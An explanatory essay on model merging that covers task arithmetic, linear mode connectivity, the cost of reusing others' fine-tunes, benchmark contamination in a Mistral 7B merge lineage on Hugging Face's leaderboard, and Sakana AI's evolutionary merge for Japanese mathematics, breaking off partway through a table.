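# Model merging as reuse of other people's fine-tuning: who pays, and what it means for attackers and the spread of capabilities

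## What merging does, why it is cheap, and who paid for the inputs

Model merging makes a new neural network by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones, with no further training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network does. Someone downloads two or more published models, combines their corresponding weights with a short formula, and saves the result. The merged model is as large as each of the inputs and takes as much compute to run. If the merge works, it has at least some of the skills of every input.

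The inputs to a merge nearly always descend from one released model, called the *base model*. A typical one is Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. When other people train a base model further on new data, such as medical questions, the result is a *fine-tune*. Companies, academics and hobbyists publish their fine-tunes on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, where anyone can download them. A fine-tune whose weights go into somebody else's merge is a *donor*.

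Merging matters for AI governance because it is cheap. A person who merges models gets some of the effect of training without collecting data or running any training, whether they are a hobbyist or someone with harmful aims. How much they benefit depends on which donor models exist and how much of the cost the makers of those models have actually covered.

### Task vectors and task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave merging the form that much later work builds on. Take the weights of a fine-tune and subtract the weights of its base model. The difference is the *task vector*: one number for each weight, recording how far fine-tuning moved it and in which direction. *Task arithmetic* adds such vectors back to the base, each multiplied by a scaling coefficient λ:

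merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2) + …

With one donor and λ = 1, the formula returns the donor. When there are several donors, the coefficients set how much of each donor's training goes into the merge. The formula doesn't specify the coefficients, so Ilharco and colleagues chose them by testing different values on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training.

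A toy model with three weights is enough to show how merging works. Suppose donor A is fine-tuned for programming and donor B for Japanese.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Donor A | 1.4 | −2.0 | 0.3 |
| Donor B | 0.9 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Task vector A | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector B | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Merge, both λ = 1 | 1.3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
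| Merge, both λ = ½ | 1.15 | −1.75 | 0.5 |

With both coefficients at 1, the merge keeps all of the change to the second weight, which only B's training moved. The two fine-tunes moved the first weight in opposite directions, so its merged value lies between the donors' values. They also moved the third weight in opposite directions, but by the same amount, 0.2, so the merge returns it to the base value. With both coefficients at ½, the merge is the average of the two donors. Whenever the coefficients add up to 1, the base weights drop out of the formula, so merging does not require downloading the base.

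Collisions like the one on the third weight mostly did not ruin merges in the image models that Ilharco and colleagues studied, apparently because task vectors for different tasks pointed in nearly unrelated directions. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, on eight tasks such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs. Merges of two fine-tunes kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy that the separate models had on their own tasks. Accuracy fell as more fine-tunes were merged, but the best single model combining all eight still kept 91.2%.

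Coefficients can also be negative. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of general language ability.

Later methods mostly keep this approach but differ in how they handle collisions, which the literature calls interference. TIES drops the smallest changes, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. In the toy model, the first weight would keep A's full +0.4. DARE sets a random share of each task vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. SLERP blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. *Model Merging*, a 2025 conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, cites a finding that the methods perform similarly when the base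 model is strong, so the choice may matter less than the number of methods suggests.

### Which models can be merged

Anyone can average two models whose weights have the same shapes, but whether the average works depends mostly on how much training history the models share.

To test a pair of models, researchers merge them in different proportions, (1 − α) × model A + α × model B, with α running from 0 to 1. For each merge they measure the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts test data. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which a merge's loss exceeds the average of the two models' own losses, weighted in the same proportions. If the barrier is about zero, every weighted average of the two models works about as well as the models themselves.

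Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers. They trained two copies of an untrained network on the same data in different random orders. In all but the smallest network, error rose to the level of random guessing along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. This rise in error disappeared when the copies shared the early part of their training. Sharing the first 3% was enough for one small network, while a much larger one needed 20%.

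Donors share far more than that, because fine-tuning starts from the weights produced by pretraining, the long first phase of training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two fine-tunes of one pretrained image model. They found clear barriers between models trained on the same task from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tunes were also much closer together. On one collection of photographs, the distance between two fine-tunes was 193, compared with 815 for two models trained from scratch.

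Distance matters because it limits the damage that averaging can do. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the bound. If K is the steepest curvature of the loss surface, then

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (K / 8) × distance².

If we use Neyshabur and colleagues' distances and assume the same K in both cases, the guarantee is about 18 times tighter for the fine-tunes. The guarantee is only an upper bound and doesn't predict the actual loss, but it is consistent with the survey's judgement that a shared pretrained starting point is "the single most important factor" in connecting language models.

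Pretraining is usually pictured as carrying a model into a wide basin in the loss landscape, and ordinary fine-tuning as moving it around on the basin's floor. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that this picture is fairly literal. When they added random noise to a language model's weights, its benchmark scores stayed nearly the same up to a certain distance from the original weights, beyond which its abilities collapsed. Larger models have larger basins.

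Independently trained models are also hard to merge because the units inside a network layer have no natural order. Shuffling the units, and their connections to match, produces a network that behaves identically but has entirely different-looking weights. A layer of just ten units has 3.6 million such orderings. Two models trained from scratch may both have a unit that responds to digits, but it may be third in one and eighth in the other, so averaging blends it with something unrelated. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model avoid this problem because fine-tuning leaves the units where pretraining put them.

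Researchers can sometimes undo the shuffling. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained two small language models from scratch and found a loss barrier of 4.35 under plain averaging. Rearranging one model's weights to resemble the other's reduced the barrier to 1.57, and learning the best rearrangement reduced it to 0.41. Learning the rearrangement took a quarter of a pass through the training data, compared with five passes to train each model, so this method needs some of the data and computing that merging otherwise avoids. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to publicly released models trained independently of each other. The rule that such models can't be usefully averaged may therefore weaken, but it is still the sensible default for somebody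 downloading models from Hugging Face today.

A common ancestor is no guarantee either. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) distinguishes matching shapes, which software can check as it loads the files, from the absence of a barrier, which somebody has to measure. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found no barrier between the base and post-trained versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. (*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining.) Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B come from the same family and have the same architecture as their base, but their makers continued pretraining them on code and mathematics. On the line from each of them to the base, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. A rise of 6.7 nats means that the model gives the correct next piece of text about 1/800 of the probability it gave before, on a geometric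 average.

The evidence is mixed for lighter training. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found no significant barrier between versions of one model trained by two very different methods, reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. But *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found a sharp barrier between two *adapters* (small files of weight changes that people publish separately from the base model) for the same base model. Part of that barrier arises because the measure penalises models that write longer answers, but the study reports that this does not explain all of it.

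*Compatible* models share an architecture and a close enough training ancestor that arithmetic on their weights can produce a working model. A *donor pool* is all the published fine-tunes that are compatible with one another. Some task vectors even still work when applied to a newer base model. Compatibility alone does little to establish whether a typical member of the pool is worth merging.

### What the arithmetic saves

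A common rule of thumb puts the computing cost of training at six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or a piece of one: two to make a prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Merging two such donors takes three to six operations per weight, depending on whether one averages the donors directly or combines their differences from the base model. The total is about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 160 million times fewer.

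The number of weights appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, leaving only the length of the donors' training. A merge takes the same amount of computing whether that training lasted an afternoon or three months, so the longer it lasted, the more computing the person merging avoids.

The ratio of 160 million is a bad guide to what merging saves in practice, because the fine-tune's 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations are not many. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has a nominal peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that training usually uses. At 40% of that peak, the fine-tune takes 12,000 seconds, a little over three hours, on one GPU. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $10. Merging also takes time, mostly for downloading the models. At two bytes per weight, the base and two donors total 48 gigabytes, which takes about an hour to download at 100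 megabits a second. The arithmetic then takes an ordinary processor a few seconds.

Merging therefore saves only about ten dollars of computing on a small fine-tune, and most of the real saving is probably in the data. A hundred million tokens make some 200,000 examples of 500 tokens each. If experts wrote them for a dollar apiece, a low price, they would cost $200,000. Many people pay a small fraction of this because they fine-tune on public datasets or on text that another model has written, but somebody still has to choose the data, clean it and find out whether it teaches the right thing. The first run rarely produces the model that gets published. Twenty failed runs add only $200 in GPU time at these prices, but each needs a person who can tell that it failed and guess why. Crisostomi (2026) makes a similar point about expertise in *Model Merging*: fine-tuning demands custom code and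 delicate settings, whereas merging can require only picking a few coefficients, on consumer hardware and sometimes without any GPU.

Computing becomes a significant part of the saving when the donors are large or come from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each problem and training favours the ones that score well. A made-up but not extravagant run might use 10,000 problems, 16 attempts at each, 8,000 tokens per attempt and ten rounds. The model would then have to generate and learn from 1.28 × 10¹⁰ tokens. At eight operations per weight per token, an 8-billion-weight model needs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 570 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above, and in practice more, since generating text uses GPUs less efficiently. A 70-billion-weight model needs nearly nine times as much computing. Merging two donors of this kind still takes a few operations per weight.

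### Who pays for what

| Cost | Who pays | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | The base model's developer | Once per base model |
| Data, training, failed runs and expertise behind a donor | The donor's maker | Once per donor |
| Finding and downloading donors | The person merging | Every merge |
| The arithmetic | The person merging | Every merge, but negligible |
| Choosing coefficients and testing | The person merging | Every candidate merge |

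The last row is easy to underestimate. Scoring a candidate merge of 8 billion weights on 200 test questions, at 1,000 tokens per question and two operations per weight per token, takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 100,000 times as many as making the candidate. Scoring 1,500 candidates takes as much computing as the fine-tune in the example above. Crisostomi writes that the evolutionary searches some people use to find good coefficients involve thousands of evaluations, and gives this as the reason such searches are out of reach on consumer hardware.

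A merge made with default settings, without a search, may be worse than one of its donors. *EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of merging ten fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight benchmarks. Task arithmetic beat the best single donor on only three of the eight, each time by less than two percentage points, and on a test of school mathematics it scored 26.0% against the best donor's 32.5%. The team's own method, which repeatedly scores candidate merges on 200 validation examples per benchmark and learns from the scores, beat the best donor on six benchmarks and reached 43.4% in mathematics. The team made all ten donors from one collection of training data, so they were probably easier to combine than models from unrelated developers would be.

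Ilharco and colleagues had already used strangers' models in 2022. They searched Hugging Face for fine-tunes compatible with T5-base, a text model from Google, and found 427. For each of four language tasks, they tried adding each of the 427 task vectors to a fine-tune of their own and kept the donor and coefficient that did best on held-out data. This meant scoring at least 1,708 merges. The average result rose by half a point, from 78.1 to 78.6. They paid for the searching and testing, but nothing towards training the 427 models.

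A merge costs the person doing it almost nothing, provided the search stays modest. The full cost of the skills in it includes what the donors' makers spent and what the base model's developer spent before them. Most makers train a model for their own reasons, however, and once they have published it, one more merge costs society as little as it costs the person merging. If the merge replaces a training run that somebody would otherwise have paid for, it even saves resources. The low price depends on a supply of donor models that the people merging do not pay for. Somebody who wants a skill that no compatible donor has must collect the data and do the training at the ordinary price, and can use merging only afterwards, to combine that skill with others.

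## Mistral 7B: merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2024

Merging language models became a popular hobby at the end of 2023, mostly with versions of one base model, Mistral 7B. The French company Mistral AI had released it in September under a licence that lets anyone modify and republish it. With 7 billion weights, it was small enough to fine-tune on a single rented GPU. Hugging Face released its own fine-tune, Zephyr-7b-beta, about a month later, and by December there were public fine-tunes for chat, programming, mathematics and science.

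Many people combined them with MergeKit, a free program by the software engineer Charles Goddard. The user writes a short text file listing the donor models, the merging method and the coefficients. MergeKit processes the models a piece at a time, so the computer doesn't need enough memory to hold them all. According to *Arcee AI and mergekit unite* (McQuade and Goddard, 2024), it runs on an ordinary processor, or faster on a GPU with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. Goddard and colleagues described the tool in a paper later that year. Maxime Labonne, who writes tutorials on language models and publishes models as mlabonne, made LazyMergekit, a notebook that runs MergeKit from a web browser.

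### One lineage, December 2023 to January 2024

In mid-January 2024, the top-ranked model with about 7 billion parameters on Hugging Face's public leaderboard was mlabonne's *NeuralBeagle14-7B* (2024). Most of the people whose models went into it named their own sources, so its ancestry is fairly easy to trace. Several steps use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. The main line runs as follows.

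1. On 5 December 2023, a user called Q-bert published *MetaMath Cybertron Starling* (2023), a merge of two donors. MetaMath-Cybertron descended from una-cybertron-7b-v2, a fine-tune by a user called fblgit. Starling-LM-7B-alpha came from a group at Berkeley, who had trained it on Nectar, their collection of ranked chatbot answers.
2. By 12 December, a group called AIDC-ai-business had trained Q-bert's merge further with DPO and published the result as Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its makers explained in the discussion *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3* that they had used parts of three public collections: Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, an edition of UltraFeedback from the data company Argilla, and Nectar.
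3. A user called viethq188 then merged Marcoroni-7B-v3 with its own parent, Q-bert's merge. This pairing produced *Rabbit 7B v2 DPO Chat* (2023) on 12 December and, according to its configuration file, *LeoScorpius 7B* at about the same time. (The description above that file gives two different parents.) viethq188 trained LeoScorpius on Nectar.
4. On 14 December, the software company Jan merged the trained LeoScorpius with a model from GreenNode to make *trinity v1* (2023).
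5. On 18 December, a group called EmbeddedLLM published *Mistral 7B Merge 14 v0.1* (2023). They had combined 14 models in equal shares, using DARE and TIES, and merged the result with trinity v1.
6. On 29 December, mlabonne merged EmbeddedLLM's model with Marcoroni-7B-v3 to make *Marcoro14 7B slerp* (2023).
7. Argilla trained that merge with DPO to make *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B slerp*. It used a cleaned copy of Intel's pairs, without ties, low-scoring answers or training data from GSM8K, a mathematics test. A longer-trained version, *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B slerp full* (2024), came out on 14 January.
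8. By the next day, mlabonne had merged Argilla's model with fblgit's UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 to make mlabonne's *Beagle14-7B* (2024). UNA-TheBeagle was based on bagel, a large mix of public datasets. An earlier version of that mix, described in *bagel dpo 7b v0.1*, included Intel's pairs and material from Winogrande, a language test.
9. On 15 January, mlabonne trained Beagle14 with DPO on Argilla's cleaned pairs and published *NeuralBeagle14 7B* (2024).

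If we count the trained version of LeoScorpius separately, this makes nine new models in the 41 days after Q-bert's merge, or one every four and a half days. The user eren23 later merged NeuralBeagle14 with another of mlabonne's models to make *NeuralDareBeagle 7B slerp*.

Most of the donors came in at the fifth step. EmbeddedLLM's *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1* (2023) lists 14 models. Three were already merges: one by Q-bert, one by v1olet, and Weyaxi's combination of OpenHermes with Intel's neural-chat. The other 11 were Mistral AI's Instruct-v0.2, ehartford's dolphin-2.2.1 and samantha-1.2, SciPhi's SciPhi-Mistral, Arc53's docsgpt, the Berkeley group's Starling, Open-Orca's OpenOrca, beowolx's MistralHermes-CodePro, TIGER-Lab's MAmmoTH, teknium's OpenHermes-2.5 and mlabonne's NeuralHermes. Across all the steps, at least 15 companies, research groups and individuals did some of the post-training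 in NeuralBeagle14.

Their shares are very unequal. If each SLERP merge takes half from each parent, as the published settings do on average, then UNA-TheBeagle supplied half of Beagle14, Marcoroni-7B-v3 a quarter, trinity v1 an eighth, and EmbeddedLLM's 14 donors the remaining eighth between them. Each of the 14 supplied less than 1%, so probably little of what TIGER-Lab taught its model about mathematics reached Beagle14 this way.

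The makers also trained on much of the same data. Some version of Intel's pairs went into at least four training runs: Marcoroni-7B-v3, NeuralHermes, Argilla's model and NeuralBeagle14. mlabonne noticed this and wrote "I might be overexploiting" the dataset. Some of these runs were cheap. In *NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, mlabonne puts the DPO training at about an hour on one A100, a data-centre GPU that rents for a few dollars an hour. The expensive part of that model was teknium's earlier work on OpenHermes.

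### Choosing merges by their scores

People largely chose donors by their scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had begun as an internal evaluation tool at Hugging Face, according to Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. At the end of 2023 it ranked models by their average on six tests:

- ARC, on school science
- HellaSwag, on choosing a plausible continuation of a text
- MMLU, on exam questions in 57 subjects
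- TruthfulQA, on questions that invite common misconceptions
- Winogrande, on working out which noun fits a sentence
- GSM8K, on school mathematics problems

Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face tested it on its own hardware, so the company in effect paid for testing, the most expensive part of merging. A person could submit several merges, keep the one with the best score and use it in the next round of merges.

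In this search, people mainly varied the donors. LeoScorpius, EmbeddedLLM's model and Beagle14 come from three different makers, but their SLERP settings contain the same eleven numbers in the same order, presumably copied from a shared example. Other developers later automated the search for settings. A commenter on ajibawa-2023's *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* complained that people were publishing versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point.

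Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even when nobody cheats, because part of the winning score is luck. The six tests have between 817 and about 14,000 questions each, which gives the average score a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. If somebody submits 100 equally good merges and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 2.5 standard errors, or one point, too high. Closely related merges get mostly the same questions right, so the exaggeration from a single round is smaller. It can build up over many rounds, since a merge tends to inherit its parents' lucky answers and people then select again on the same questions.

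### Test questions in the training data

A bigger problem was that all six tests were public, answers included. Training on a test's questions, known as *contamination*, can raise a model's score without making it any better at what the test is meant to measure.

The UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets both contained TruthfulQA questions. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert warned Hugging Face about UltraFeedback and pointed out that Zephyr-7b-beta had used it. Hugging Face asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity. Users raised the matter again in December 2023, in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, and this time traced the affected models. Their list included trinity v1 because LeoScorpius was one of the models merged into it. A commenter in *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*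 said that training on Nectar had raised LeoScorpius's TruthfulQA score from 63.95 to 68.83. Hugging Face tested the listed models, reported that they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA, and began hiding flagged models by default.

A donor passes contamination on because its task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, and task arithmetic can't add the skills without the memorised answers. Nectar reached NeuralBeagle14 through Starling, through Marcoroni-7B-v3 and through LeoScorpius, although the makers of Marcoroni used only part of Nectar, which may not have included the TruthfulQA questions. A frequent commenter called Phil337 argued in *Discussion thread* that the effect adds up, so that two donors with scores inflated by 1.5 points each give a merge inflated by nearly 3. This is quite plausible if the donors memorised different questions, because Ilharco and colleagues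 found that merges of two fine-tunes keep nearly all of what each could do, but it can't be right if both memorised the same ones.

A merge could stay in use after its makers had warned about the models in it. On 19 December, one day after publishing its merge, EmbeddedLLM announced on the model's page that it was making a new version without Starling, Q-bert's merge and trinity v1, citing the contamination reports and restrictive licences. Ten days later, mlabonne still used the old version for Marcoro14. By 21 January 2024, EmbeddedLLM (2024) had merged NeuralMarcoro14, mlabonne's DPO-trained version of Marcoro14, into a later model of its own, which brought back the three models it had removed, in diluted form.

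Marcoroni-7B-v3 was equally hard to get rid of. Its makers took it off Hugging Face, and the leaderboard staff marked its results as deleted but never flagged it as contaminated. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* (rishiraj, 2024) pointed out that many merges derived from it stayed on the leaderboard. People could also still use it in new merges. nfaheem built *Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge* on what appears to be a copy that another user had uploaded.

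In the clearest case, a user called udkai published two models, Garrulus and Turdus, and acknowledged that they were contaminated with Winogrande. Others merged them anyway. In January 2024, MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14 appeared to be contaminated, and listed merges containing Garrulus or Turdus, some of which were merges of merges. Hugging Face flagged the listed models.

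Most other cases are less certain, because the test for contamination was unreliable. It compares a model with a reference model, looking for signs that the model was trained on the benchmark's questions. Hugging Face's test had given trinity v1 0.96 out of 1 on TruthfulQA. In *Discussion thread*, one user spent a day trying to reproduce this and never got above 0.75, while another got 0.35. The second user got 0.95 for trinity v1 on GSM8K, but nearly every Mistral fine-tune scored high on GSM8K, as did Mitral 7B itself, at 0.91. Either the base model had been trained on GSM8K or the method gives many false alarms. A flag on a particular model is therefore weak evidence, and the case against the lineage rests more on the data its makers used for training.

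When the dispute reached mlabonne's own models, mlabonne agreed that they should all be flagged, wrote of being "embarrassed" to have spread contaminated models, and started again with cleaner donor models. fblgit called the affair a witch hunt. He argued in the same thread that flagging models consistently over GSM8K would remove all of the top 50 models of this size, and that Hugging Face should replace the test instead.

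### How Hugging Face labelled merges

People who trained their own models had a different grievance. In December 2023, the user ajibawa-2023 complained that when someone carefully made a fine-tune, others soon merged it and ranked above it. The user asked for a separate leaderboard for merges. Hugging Face declined because some merges were good, and introduced a "merge" tag instead. Using the tag was voluntary, but staff added it to many models and users could propose it for others.

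Hugging Face later hid tagged merges by default. gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, objected that this grouped merges with flagged and deleted models. The leaderboard's staff replied that they could hardly ever work out what data was in "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". They had also found that models merged and fine-tuned several times often did worse in actual use than their scores suggested.

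Users were trusted to tag their own merges, and an untagged merge stayed in the default ranking. The user fblgit, whose fine-tunes had been among the most merged, later complained about this in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*. Hugging Face agreed to flag untagged merges that people reported, because it considered training a big model and paying for the computing different from simply merging.

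Flagging and hiding models affected only the leaderboard ranking. Contaminated donor models could still be downloaded unless their makers had deleted them.

### How much of the improvement was real

By December 2023, the best Mistral fine-tunes and merges scored far above the base model on some tests but only slightly above it on others. A user in the discussion *Brainstorming* took the highest score that any of them had reached on each test and subtracted Mistral 7B's score. The gains were 35.3 points on GSM8K, 30.6 on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on ARC, 5.1 on HellaSwag, 4.2 on Winogrande and 1.1 on MMLU. GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the tests with the most contamination reports, account for nearly three-quarters of the total. Part of the GSM8K gain is probably genuine, since training on school mathematics problems makes a model better at solving them. General improvement is a less plausible explanation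 for the TruthfulQA gain, since MMLU rose by only about one point.

mlabonne also ran models through a second set of tests, which gives a partial check:

| | OpenHermes 2.5 | OpenChat 3.5 (January 2024) | NeuralBeagle14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 42.75 | 44.17 | 46.06 |
| GPT4All | 72.99 | 73.72 | 76.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.99 | 52.53 | 70.32 |
| BIG-bench | 40.94 | 44.40 | 47.86 |
| Average | 52.42 | 53.71 | 60.25 |

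OpenHermes is one of the 14 donors, and OpenChat is a fine-tune that rishiraj cited as free of contamination. About two-thirds of NeuralBeagle14's lead over OpenChat comes from TruthfulQA. AGIEval and BIG-bench were not on the leaderboard, so they are the fairest comparison. NeuralBeagle14 beat OpenChat by 1.9 points on AGIEval and 3.5 on BIG-bench, and it beat OpenHermes by 3.3 and 6.9. Both tests are public, so these gains may be a little inflated, but they suggest that six weeks of merging and cheap fine-tuning produced a modestly better model.

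Users came to a similar view. Phil337, who tested dozens of the models with private questions, wrote in *Discussion thread* that merges clearly outperformed their parents because they had fewer blind spots, but that their leaderboard averages were 5 to 8 points too high. For example, CatPPT, a merge whose maker had chosen the donors and data carefully, scored 72.3, almost level with the much larger Mixtral Instruct at 72.6. Phil337 put CatPPT's true level at about 67, compared with 65 for its parents. These estimates are one person's judgement, based on questions nobody else has seen. Other users were more enthusiastic, particularly about conversation and humour, which the leaderboard didn't test.

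New questions would have settled the matter better. In November 2023, three weeks before Q-bert's merge, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called for "fresh one-time exams" in *Catch me if you can!*, after studying how rephrased test questions in the training data can inflate a model's scores. Hugging Face didn't go that far, but in 2024 it started a second version of the leaderboard with harder tests, partly in response to contamination. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to the news item *Challenging Human-Level Models*. That figure covers models of every kind, and harder questions would have changed the order anyway, so it doesn't show how much the merges in particular had been overrated. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

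## Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model: a combined skill and the cost of finding it

The people who merged Mistral fine-tunes in the winter of 2023–24 mostly reused each other's settings and picked merges by their leaderboard scores. In March 2024, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, published a method for finding the settings automatically. It tried the method on a skill the leaderboard didn't test, solving mathematics problems in Japanese. Some open models were good at Japanese and others at mathematics, but according to Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024), none excelled at both. The company's researchers had first tried and failed to merge the two kinds by hand.

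*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, evolutionary merging, and its results. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version with more experiments in January 2025.

### The donors and their makers

Sakana AI used three donor models, all descended from Mistral 7B. The Japanese one, *shisa-gamma-7b-v1*, was built on Stability AI's *Japanese Stable LM Base Gamma 7B*, which the company made by continuing the pretraining of Mistral 7B on Japanese text. A group called augmxnt, with two listed members, then fine-tuned Stability AI's model on a mix of English and Japanese examples. The group wrote on the resulting model's page that it was "just sharing since it might be of interest".

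Akiba and colleagues report that Stability AI's part took 100 billion tokens and more than 10,000 GPU-hours. At six operations per weight per token, 100 billion tokens take about 4 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 2,900 hours to do this, and the older A100 would take about three times as long, so their figure is plausible.

The other two donors were English-language mathematics models. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 came from Haipeng Luo and colleagues, under a Microsoft licence that allows only non-commercial research. Abel-7B-002 came from GAIR, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Neither team published its training data, and neither did Stability AI. Sakana AI therefore couldn't have trained one model on all the donors' training data, however much it spent on computing.

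### How the search works

Sakana AI merged the three donors with DARE and TIES, which require two numbers per donor: a weight, which scales the donor's task vector, and a density, the share of the task vector that DARE keeps. Sakana AI searched for good values of these six numbers with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm.

1. The algorithm draws nine sets of six numbers at random around a centre. At the start, the centre is 0.5 for every number.
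2. The program makes a merge from each set.
3. Each merge answers 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese. Its score is the share it gets right.
4. The algorithm moves the centre towards the sets that scored best and adjusts how widely it will draw in each direction.
5. The cycle repeats until the program has tried 1,000 merges, which takes about 110 rounds. The merge with the highest score wins.

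The winning score is partly luck, just as the best of many leaderboard submissions is overrated, so the researchers tested the winner on different problems. GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions, and an existing benchmark called MGSM contains Japanese translations of the first 250. The researchers kept those 250 for the final test and translated the other 1,069 themselves for the search. They didn't search with GSM8K's separate training questions because the makers of the mathematics donors had already trained on them, which would have made the scores misleading.

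This separation prevents the search from inflating the result. It doesn't help if a donor model had already been trained on GSM8K's test questions, as people suspected of many Mistral fine-tunes.

The best settings gave the three donors similar weights, which added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the donors' changes instead of averaging them. The Japanese donor had by far the highest density, meaning that DARE kept the largest share of its changes. Akiba and colleagues suggest that 100 billion tokens of further pretraining had put more information into its task vector, so DARE could discard less of it without doing damage. The model could still be merged, although that much extra training can make merging impossible, as it did with the Qwen models for code and mathematics.

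### The scores

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese (average of nine tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, the base model | 2.0 | 55.7 |
| shisa-gamma-7b-v1 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel-7B-002 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merge of the three, without a search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Merge of the three, after the search | 52.0 | 70.5 |

The merge solved 130 of the 250 problems (52%), and the best donor solved 75 (30%). Each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the 22-point gap. Chance could easily explain the merge's lead over OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which scored 50.4%. The search produced much of the gain, since the same method scored only 35.2% when it used settings from a tutorial by Maxime Labonne instead of a search.

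The merged model also beat all three donors in general Japanese, measured by nine tests. About half of its lead over the Japanese donor comes from the mathematics test. Much of the rest comes from reading comprehension, where both mathematics donors were already better than the Japanese one.

Sakana AI repeated the experiment with Llama 2 13B, an older base model from Meta, using only two fine-tunes because the researchers couldn't find more that were suitable. The donors scored 13.2 and 8.0, and the merged model scored 31.2. More suitable fine-tunes of Mistral were available. When WizardMath's licence prevented the company from releasing its original Mistral merge for commercial use, it made another with Arithmo2-Mistral-7B, which had a permissive licence, and that merge scored 52.4. The company also merged the Japanese donor with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about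 images. On a benchmark of pictures from Japan, the merged model scored 51.2, compared with LLaVA's 41.1.

However, people can only swap donors within a pool. In *shisa-gamma-7b-v1 1 million downloads*, the Japanese donor's makers called its continuing popularity "a little alarming", since stronger models had come out. Their March 2025 model averaged 70.4 on their Japanese tests, compared with 53.9 for the old one. But they built it on Llama 3.1, so nobody could average its weights with those of WizardMath or Abel.

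People still had to choose the donor models. To test how much a bad choice would hurt, Akiba and colleagues added fine-tunes unrelated to Japanese or mathematics, such as a biomedical model and several for European languages. In a slightly modified search, the score was 50.0 with no irrelevant donors, 48.4 with four and 40.8 with eight. A few irrelevant donors evidently do little harm, but too many lower the score considerably.

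### How much the donors could already do

A good part of the jump from 30.0 to 52.0, which looks like a new ability, comes from how the researchers marked the answers. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, so a model that solved a problem in English got no credit. In English, WizardMath solves 83.2% of GSM8K, so it was much better at these problems than its 18.4 suggests. The merged model still scores 31 points below WizardMath's English result.

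Akiba and colleagues also ran the 250 problems under the usual rules of the general Japanese suite, which show the model a few worked examples first:

| Model | Main test (%) | With worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 20.4 |
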